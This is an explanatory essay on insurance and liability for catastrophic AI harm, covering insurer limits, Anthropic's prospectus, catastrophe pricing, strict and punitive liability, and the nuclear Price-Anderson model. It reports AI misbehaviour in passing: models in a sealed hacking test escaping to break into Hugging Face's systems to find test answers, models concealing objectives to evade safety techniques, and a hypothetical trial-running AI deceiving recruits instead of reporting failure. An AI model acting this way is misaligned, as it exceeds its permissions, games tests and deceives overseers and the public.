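The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million, less than the $500 million policy in the water-plant example. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that develop leading models. CSIS notes that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for property damage, so the limit on AI cover reflects how insurers view this particular risk.

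Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short without a catastrophe. It did not cover all of the $1.5 billion that the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that the company has promised some other parties unlimited protection against certain losses, and that insurance for its directors is becoming more expensive.

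Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside for claims and may buy reinsurance from outside companies. Without reinsurance, it adds nothing to what victims could collect, because its money comes from the parent company.

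Self-insurance can still be worth more than any policy on sale if the developer is rich enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand in October 2026 at $131 billion, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But he puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. After a catastrophe, Anthropic could lose customers just as victims began to sue, and its suppliers would be claiming the same money. An outside insurer would cover less, but its payment would not depend on the developer surviving.

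Developers also use contracts to limit what they may owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers have comparable terms. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $100,000 and lost $10 million could recover at most $100,000. Copyright claims are an important exception. The cap would not reduce a claim by the woman in the town because, unlike the customer, she never agreed to it, even if the customer had little bargaining power. She might, however, have to prove that the developer was careless.

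In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safeguards off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering such an incident. It asked for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing to strengthen defenses across the industry, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper in September. The incident did little lasting damage, but it showed that a test can expose outsiders to harm before a developer has released anything. The Insurance Services Office had already confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

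### Anthropic's warning to investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on October 26 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that a severe incident might be too much for the whole insurance industry. The company also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

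Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely. But the prospectus also describes specific problems that make the warning more than a formality. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. If the developer may become less able to judge its own models, an insurer will find it even harder to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

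An investor who reads this can refuse the shares, demand a lower price or sell later, and she cannot lose more than she paid. An insurer can exclude AI from its policies or cap its payouts. The public can do none of these things about the danger itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. A document addressed to the public would help to meet the information condition for consent, but readers would still have no way to decline the risks it described.

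The insurers' reluctance also weakens any claim that the public would obviously accept the risk if it understood AI. Insurers are paid to take on risks, yet they are limiting their exposure to this one. They are judging a financial risk rather than a danger to their own lives, and they may refuse a modest risk simply because they cannot price it. Even so, a developer can hardly presume that people would accept a danger without payment when insurers will not fully cover it for a premium.

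### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers usually estimate a risk from past losses. This method gives a probability of zero to any loss that has never happened, which is too low for some AI disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing detailed stories about disasters that have not happened, which underwriters would then price.

They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Their procedure tries to move events from the last group into the second, where somebody can estimate them. It has six steps:

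1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what and where it could have been stopped.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
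5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. If underwriters put the chance of such an attack at one in 2,000 a year and the loss at $40 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If a power failure in a second scenario has a one-in-500 chance each year and would cause a $5 billion loss, it adds $10 million. An analyst who relied only on history would estimate the combined expected loss at zero instead of $30 million a year.

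In the mathematical version, λ is the yearly frequency of an imagined kind of event and ξ is its average cost, so the expected loss is λξ. An analyst without the procedure might still think of the event by chance, with probability π, so on average she will underestimate the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. If π were 0.1 for both stories, she would miss an average of $27 million of the $30 million expected loss.

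Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, so that a gripping story does not automatically receive a high probability. They think writing the stories could calm exaggerated fears as well as correct complacency, because a disaster may look less plausible once someone has to describe each step. A detailed story is useful even if the price is wrong, because it shows where somebody could have intervened.

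However, the chance that terrorists will attack those particular trains on one particular morning is almost zero. For the estimate to be useful, the story must represent a class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide where the class ends. If two classes overlap, the agency will count some losses twice. The total will also omit disasters that nobody has imagined, however many stories the agency writes.

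### Making insurers estimate AI disasters

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress created a program in which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call", in which it asks insurers what an imaginary attack would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

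In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The scenario includes the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Each insurer calculates its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much it, other insurers and the government would pay. A statistical firm combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see individual companies' figures. The total exceeded $240 billion in one modeled attack on nuclear power plants.

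Participation in the Treasury's exercise has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. The program costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Lloyd's also runs disaster exercises, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the Treasury's in 2017. An AI version could use the same staff and methods, and it would require insurers to examine policies that may cover AI without mentioning it.

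Carpenter and colleagues argue that many effects of an AI catastrophe would be familiar, though they accept that it could be larger than any terrorist attack and could set off other catastrophes around the world. A hospital without power loses roughly the same amount whether a person or an AI system attacked the grid, so insurers can use what they already know about the damage.

This is a good reply about the size of the loss, but not about its probability. The terrorism exercise mainly estimates what a given attack would cost, not how likely it is, and a premium depends on both. If insurers agreed that an AI-assisted attack would cost $40 billion but disagreed on whether its chance was one in 100 or one in 10,000 a year, their estimates of the expected annual loss would range from $4 million to $400 million. The AI version would have to include probability estimates as well, as *Dark Speculation*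 proposes.

### Are the prices only guesses?

One objection is that underwriters would be guessing. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that an imagined catastrophe offers "no reality check", but it treats underwriters' mistakes as random errors that make the estimates less precise and leave the average correct. That assumption is doubtful, because underwriters who read the same research and use similar models may all be wrong in the same direction, and consulting more underwriters would not correct the error.

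Defenders can point to other catastrophes that insurers learned to cover. In the autumn of 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, but there is now a thriving market for terrorism insurance. Cyber insurers started without reliable records of past losses, according to EconoFact. Catastrophe bonds pay investors a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, these bonds already cover cyberattacks as well as natural disasters. An insurer or investor does not need to know the exact odds if it can charge extra for uncertainty and survive the loss.

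These examples show that people will trade on rough estimates, but each market had an advantage that AI catastrophe insurance lacks. The government pays most terrorism losses above a threshold, so private insurers have never had to price the worst attacks alone. Hurricanes strike often enough for insurers to check their models against real storms. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS credits a series of large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 with supplying the loss records that insurers needed.

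Insurers learn very slowly from experience that they have mispriced a rarer disaster. If the true chance is one in 100 a year, there is a 90 percent probability that ten years will pass without the event. If it is one in 1,000, the probability is 99 percent. Ten quiet years would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, although expected losses under the two figures differ by a factor of ten. AI models also change so quickly that the risk may not stay the same for even one year. Insurers can respond by charging for the higher figure, but for AI catastrophes they have mostly kept their limits low instead.

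## Would compulsory liability and insurance make AI developers safer?

Insurers sell little cover for AI catastrophes. Developers also have little reason to buy it, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Governments could make developers liable for more of the harm they cause and require them to insure against it. Supporters of these measures want victims to be paid, but they care more about prevention. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to make one less likely.

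### The losses a company can ignore

Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $400 billion of damage. The expected harm is $4 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. This gap, called the judgment-proof problem, lets the company ignore almost 99 percent of the damage.

Suppose also that $500 million a year of extra testing and security would halve the chance of disaster. This would prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year, four times its cost. The company would save only $25 million, so it would not make the investment if it cared only about money.

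Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap but not close it. Trout estimates that even a company with several policies can buy at most about $20 billion of property and liability cover. If the developer had to carry that much, and its premium reflected its true risk, halving the chance of disaster would save it $125 million a year, mostly in premiums. The safety investment would pay for itself only with at least $95 billion of cover.

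The largest developers are much richer than this one. Trout points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt them. In 2025 he thought it might bankrupt Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's count had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. He concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not what mainly distorts developers' decisions. However, the $20 billion is a limit on what insurers can supply, not an estimate of a catastrophe's cost. A $400 billion loss would be about three times Anthropic's money on hand, so even a rich company could be unable to pay for a large enough disaster.

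Trout gives more weight to other pressures. Developers are racing for a market that some of their leaders think will decide humanity's future. Each pays for all of its own safety research, while its rivals share the benefits. One bad accident could turn the public against the whole industry, yet each company would rather its rivals paid to prevent it. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

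### Insurance without liability

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Suppose a law makes the $5 billion developer buy a $500 million policy against its 1 percent chance of disaster. If the developer would certainly be liable, the insurer should expect to pay $5 million a year. If victims would win only one case in twenty, the expected payout falls to $250,000, although the danger to the public is the same. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* when the group's draft suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they impose.

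Under American negligence law, victims could easily lose. They must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually interpret this narrowly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has written several of the main proposals on AI liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran the standard tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable if a criminal got past its safeguards, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. The woman who fell ill after the attack on her town's water plant could therefore lose her case.

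Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to AI development, as they already do to a few activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A developer could then be liable even if it had followed the industry's best practices, so it would have to consider whether those practices were good enough and, if not, whether to release the model at all.

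### What the law requires now

The European Union has gone further toward strict liability than the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for deaths, injuries and some property damage caused by a defect, even if they were not careless, and they cannot avoid this liability by contract. An injured person can claim without having bought the product, but must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

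In most EU countries, developers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could matter a great deal for AI. The directive also does not require insurance. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive intended to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

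In the United States, victims mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that its successor, SB 53, focuses on reporting and caps penalties at $1 million. A fine of that size is trivial to a company that spends billions on a model. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

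Members of Congress have proposed both to widen and to limit liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools used by doctors and other professionals if the developers publish certain information about their models.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

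The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that the campaign group released in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage over a 12-month period could be added together to reach their respective thresholds. The bill would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which currently limits it to a few developers.

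A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own or in an unexpected way. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. This would help when a poor company had modified a rich company's model. If the $5 billion developer had done so, victims could collect the other $395 billion from the richer company.

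The bill has a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that released one would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the model caused in the next five years, including through versions that other people had altered. The rule is harsh because the company cannot monitor the copies or take them back, though its defenders can reply that this is a reason to think harder before releasing the model. Few developers would accept five years of unlimited liability for strangers' conduct, so the rule might end open releases of the most powerful models, which researchers and small businesses use.

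Businesses that deploy a model, cloud providers, end users and universities would be exempt unless they were affiliated with the developer. They would still be liable under other laws, so the townspeople could sue the water plant's operator for neglecting its security. The bill would also cancel any contract term that made customers give up their claims, go to private arbitration or reimburse the developer. Developers use such terms to shift liability to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

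This would make it much easier for the woman in the town to win her case. Her lawyers would no longer need to prove that the developer was careless, only that the model caused the harm and that the harm was large enough. The thresholds would produce odd results, since a developer would be strictly liable for 100 deaths but not for 99. A more serious weakness is that the bill does not require insurance. If the developer owed $400 billion and had $5 billion, its victims would receive just over one cent for each dollar, and its incentive to prevent the disaster would still be limited to the $5 billion it could lose.

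### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that no company or insurer could pay for. Since courts could not collect the money afterwards, he wants them to collect it earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. They would do so by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's actual losses.

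Weil gives the example of an AI system that is running a trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. Instead of reporting the problem, it tricks or pressures people into joining, and some of them become ill and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil would make the defendant pay for risking that greater harm as well as for the patients' injuries.

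Suppose that releasing the system created a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss that nobody could insure, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose also a 1 percent chance of an accident like the one in the drug trial. To make the developer bear that expected loss, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages whenever such an accident happened, because 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million. If the patients' injuries came to $20 million, the developer would owe them $10.02 billion.

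Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

where N is the expected uninsurable harm from the release, Cₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation and Cₜ is all the compensable harm that the release was expected to cause. In the drug trial, N is $100 million, Cₚ is $20 million and Cₜ is 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this kind of accident also halve the uninsurable risk, Eₚ is 1. If they reduce it by only a tenth, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average for all the compensable harms, so in this example, where there is only one kind of accident, the fraction is 1 and S is $10 billion.

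A developer might respond by preventing the accidents that reveal a danger without reducing the danger itself, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The formula offers some protection because the charge per accident rises as accidents become rarer. If the developer cut the chance of an accident to 0.1 percent but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, each accident would cost it $100 billion instead of $10 billion. This works only if the developer can pay, however, and a company that eliminated such accidents completely would pay nothing, while the public would lose the warning they provide.

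The proposal therefore runs into the judgment-proof problem again. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most anyone can insure. If that maximum is Trout's $20 billion, punitive damages can account for a $20 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 warnings, but only a $200 billion one with ten. At $10 million per life, accounting for human extinction would require about four million warnings. According to a Harvard College talk announcement (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that large awards can be collected.

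Courts would find the awards difficult to calculate and perhaps impossible to uphold. Weil would have juries rely on experts who test the model and estimate what a reasonable developer should have known at its release. But if one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001 percent and another at 0.1 percent, the charge for the drug-trial accident would be either $1 billion or $100 billion. The US Supreme Court has also held, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, and here they would be 500 times as large. Weil's purpose is to charge for a risk rather than to punish, but judges might not accept the distinction.

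The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule in 2023, called "Foom Liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson would multiply the damages for a smaller accident according to how much it resembled that scenario. A court would count how many of eight warning signs, including deception, self-improvement and resistance to the owner's control, had contributed to the harm. The developer would owe (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the victims' loss, N is the number of signs counted, and lawmakers choose M and F.

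Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 3. The drug-trial accident, with losses of $20 million, would cost the developer $567 million if three signs were present and $5.1 billion if five were. A jury can count signs more easily than it can estimate the chance of extinction. But M and F are not tied to the actual size of the risk, so lawmakers could set them too low to matter or high enough to stop the industry. A blog post also titled *Foom Liability* (2023) describes a first reaction that the proposal would nearly ban artificial general intelligence.

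### How an insurer could reduce the danger

An insurer can adjust premiums, monitor customers and turn some away. It can also require particular safeguards as a condition of cover. For example, it could hire experts to attack a developer's models before release, and cancel the policy if the developer did not fix the weaknesses they found.

Insurers have sometimes been very good at making their customers safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses workplace injuries as its main example. American states made employers clearly liable for these injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better machinery would probably have prevented some injuries anyway. A study of US drivers offers more direct evidence. Drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange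 for a possible discount tended to be safer already, but they also became 30 percent safer.

Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most likely when a company's other incentives are weak. A business that sells a faulty product usually loses customers, so its insurer has little to add, but a business may harm strangers without losing any customers. Studies of pollution insurance support him. Insurance has sometimes made companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about large oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

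Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and would benefit if governments made developers buy it. He finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

### The evidence from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff argue that AI insurance would do little for safety. They base this on what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would identify which defenses stopped attacks and give discounts to companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

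The cyber insurance market grew, but few of the discounts appeared. Companies hid many attacks, so insurers had poor data, and hackers changed their methods faster than insurers could model them. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems, so they could learn that a company encrypted its data but not that it did so badly. Most set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised them.

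Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this, because AI systems are even harder to assess and change even faster. If two developers of the same size paid the same premium, and only one spent $500 million on safety, the premium would give neither a financial reason to spend that money. Insurers can also save money by fighting claims instead of preventing harm. Some cyber insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because plaintiffs could use those findings as evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

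Trout agrees about the lawyers and recommends strict liability, since a developer that must pay regardless of fault gains less by hiding its mistakes. But he argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some safeguards that customers must adopt, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also defends crude premiums. A developer whose premium rises with wider deployment has a reason to limit deployment, even if making its models safer doesn't lower the premium.

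Trout also notes that insurers paid only 32 percent of their cyber premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when people suddenly began working from home on insecure systems. These figures show that insurers charged enough overall, helped by low limits and long lists of exclusions, but not that insured companies suffered fewer attacks. The pessimists have better evidence on that point, and CSIS agrees with them that the cyber market matured without developing a good way to verify customers' security.

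The comparison with cyber insurance is less convincing for the largest AI developers. A cyber insurer has too many customers to study each one, but an insurer of frontier developers would have only a few and could keep engineers at each. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments set requirements in advance for testing and accident reporting. They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties, but a regulator, unlike an insurer, can compel every company to report its failures.

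### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout accepts that insurance often fails and tries to identify when it works. Liability should be clear and preferably strict. Insurers should have a few large customers rather than many small ones, and the policies should be big enough that a payout would hurt the insurer. People in the industry say that policies above about $100 million get much more attention. Insurers that specialize in one industry do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. Competition can weaken prevention, because an insurer that pays for safety research may lose the safer customer to a cheaper rival. Insurers cope badly with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, and with deliberate crimes, which would include the attack on the water plant.

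He also examined how well insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe. Cyber insurance has been profitable. Nuclear insurance premiums in the 1970s implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study estimated one in 20,000 years. Later experience showed that the insurers were much closer. Life insurers, who had planned for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, insurers had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it.

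Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know it exists, even with little data, and fail when they have not thought of it. This suggests they could price AI-assisted attacks on power grids, which people have discussed for years, but not harms nobody has yet imagined. The conclusion also rests on only four cases, and in three of them governments or strict policy limits protected insurers from the worst losses.

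He uses these findings to compare two ways of making developers buy insurance.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate, which Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Mostly small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for attacks on infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction |
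| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Financially strong insurers, but no pure captives |

Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their owner, because they aren't independent enough to refuse their owner anything. If they were allowed, the richest developers would use them to avoid outside scrutiny, and smaller competitors would have to pay very high premiums or go without cover.

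Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, but he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. A government that required $2 billion of cover would therefore have to push developers to form a mutual insurer or force insurers to share the risk. Even $2 billion would barely change the incentives of the developer in the earlier example, because halving its risk would save it $35 million a year instead of $25 million. The mandate would have to work mainly by bringing in experts who could demand safeguards.

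Weil and Trout disagree about what should happen if a developer cannot get cover. Weil thinks that if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium, the system is working. Trout says that stopping AI development because no insurance was available would be a "pyrrhic victory". Weil is right if the premium is high because the company is dangerous. But insurers also refuse risks they do not understand, which would stop careful and careless developers alike. Forcing insurers to cover every developer would prevent this, but they could then no longer turn away reckless developers.

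### Insurers or auditors

Many policymakers prefer to have outside auditors check developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut is running a pilot in which certification by such an organization would help a company in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given certified developers a shield from liability.

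*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that these plans have a serious flaw, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did this with the agencies that rated their securities. Governments could revoke lenient auditors' licenses, but to recognize those auditors, officials would need the expertise that auditors were meant to supply. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it loses its own money if it approves a dangerous developer.

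Supporters of auditing often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they would have to pay if electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because a faulty toaster would usually harm the people who bought it. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so they could not punish the developer by buying something else.

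On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and Weil's criticism applies because the companies will hire the auditors themselves. An audit may still find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. But an auditor who missed a fatal flaw would mainly lose reputation and future business, while an insurer could lose $2 billion.

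That advantage disappears for the largest disasters. An insurer that has sold a $2 billion policy loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $400 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Weil accepts this, saying that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. He also argues that the same precautions, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, reduce both insurable and uninsurable risks. This is probably true of many precautions, but not all, because developers might suppress accidents that would serve as warnings.

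### Safer people who still have no say

Even a perfect liability system would leave the woman in the town exposed to some danger. It would encourage developers to spend on safety until another dollar prevented less than a dollar of expected harm. In the first example, the developer would spend $500 million to halve the chance of disaster. If no further precaution was worth its cost, the company would release the model with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing $400 billion of damage. That decision might be reasonable, but the company and its insurer would have made it without involving her.

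If a legislature required insurance, voters would have some influence over the minimum cover and which catastrophes it included, but insurers would still decide whether a particular model was safe enough to insure. The Future of Life Institute's bill would ban waivers, so developers could not treat a click on the terms of service as acceptance of catastrophic risk. The ban would protect people's right to claim compensation after a disaster, but it would not let them refuse the risk beforehand.

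The money would not go to most of the people at risk either. Developers would pay premiums to insurers, and Weil's punitive damages would go to the people hurt in an accident. The patients in the drug trial would collect $10 billion for a danger that everyone had faced. A legislature could divide the award among the whole public, which would be fairer, but the public still would not have consented to the risk.

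## Who would pay for losses beyond any insurer's means?

A compulsory $2 billion policy would cover 0.5% of a $400 billion disaster. Congress faced a similar shortfall in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Few were willing to invest, because a bad accident could have cost more than any power company or insurer could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and most proposals for AI borrow from it.

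### How the nuclear scheme works

The Act arranges the money in layers, each of which pays only when the previous one has run out. Insurers pay first. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the owner of each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. A single pool of insurance companies provides it. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That premium is 0.3 percent of the limit. At the 6 to 10 percent that insurers quoted to Trout for AI catastrophes, the same cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

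If the damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that provides up to about $15 billion. The owners pay only after an accident, so the money depends on their ability to raise it then. If the damages exceed this amount too, they owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

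The companies owe nothing beyond that. Congress has committed itself to deciding whether victims need more help, but it has not promised any amount. A $400 billion accident would use up every layer:

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | 0.1% |
| All reactor owners together | About $15 billion | 3.8% |
| The surcharge on reactor owners | About $0.75 billion | 0.2% |
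| Nobody, unless Congress acts | About $384 billion | 95.9% |

Victims could count on about four cents for each dollar lost. Property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them, so a family living near a reactor cannot make up the difference by insuring its own house.

Critics call the Act a subsidy to the nuclear industry, as EBSCO notes. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing the $400 billion accident. The expected harm is $4 million a year, but the companies would bear only about $160,000 of it. The cap accounts for only part of the difference, because without it a power company would still go bankrupt long before it had paid the other $384 billion. Abolishing the cap would therefore give victims only the company's remaining assets.

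### The neighbors who objected to the cap

In the 1970s, Duke Power was building two nuclear plants near Charlotte, North Carolina. Forty people who lived nearby sued, along with a labor union and a local organization, the Carolina Environmental Study Group. The liability cap at the time was $560 million per accident. A 1957 government study had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The fund would have covered 8% of that damage.

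A federal judge ruled for the neighbors in 1977, finding that the cap encouraged carelessness and took away victims' rights without giving them enough in return. The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), and no justice dissented. The Court accepted that any figure for the cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought Congress had acted rationally in choosing one.

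The Court also considered what the neighbors had received in exchange for their right to unlimited damages. After a serious accident, they could collect from a guaranteed fund without proving that the company had been careless, even if the company went bankrupt. Congress had also promised to take whatever further action it thought necessary. The Court called this a "reasonably just substitute" for an ordinary lawsuit.

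Nine months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. The total, including legal costs, came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The guarantee worked well for an accident of this size, but the layer of coverage that all the reactor owners share has never paid anything.

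The exchange may well have been good for the neighbors, because an ordinary lawsuit against a company that was bankrupt or had followed every rule might have brought them less. But the Court was judging whether the terms were fair, and the neighbors had sued because they did not accept them. They were in a similar position to people whom Posner would regard as compensated in advance.

The comparison with consent is even weaker because the Act that capped the neighbors' compensation also made the reactors possible. To show that they had a right to sue, the neighbors argued that Duke Power could not have built the plants without the Act, and the Court agreed. If the neighbors had been able to refuse the exchange, they would have avoided both the cap and the reactors.

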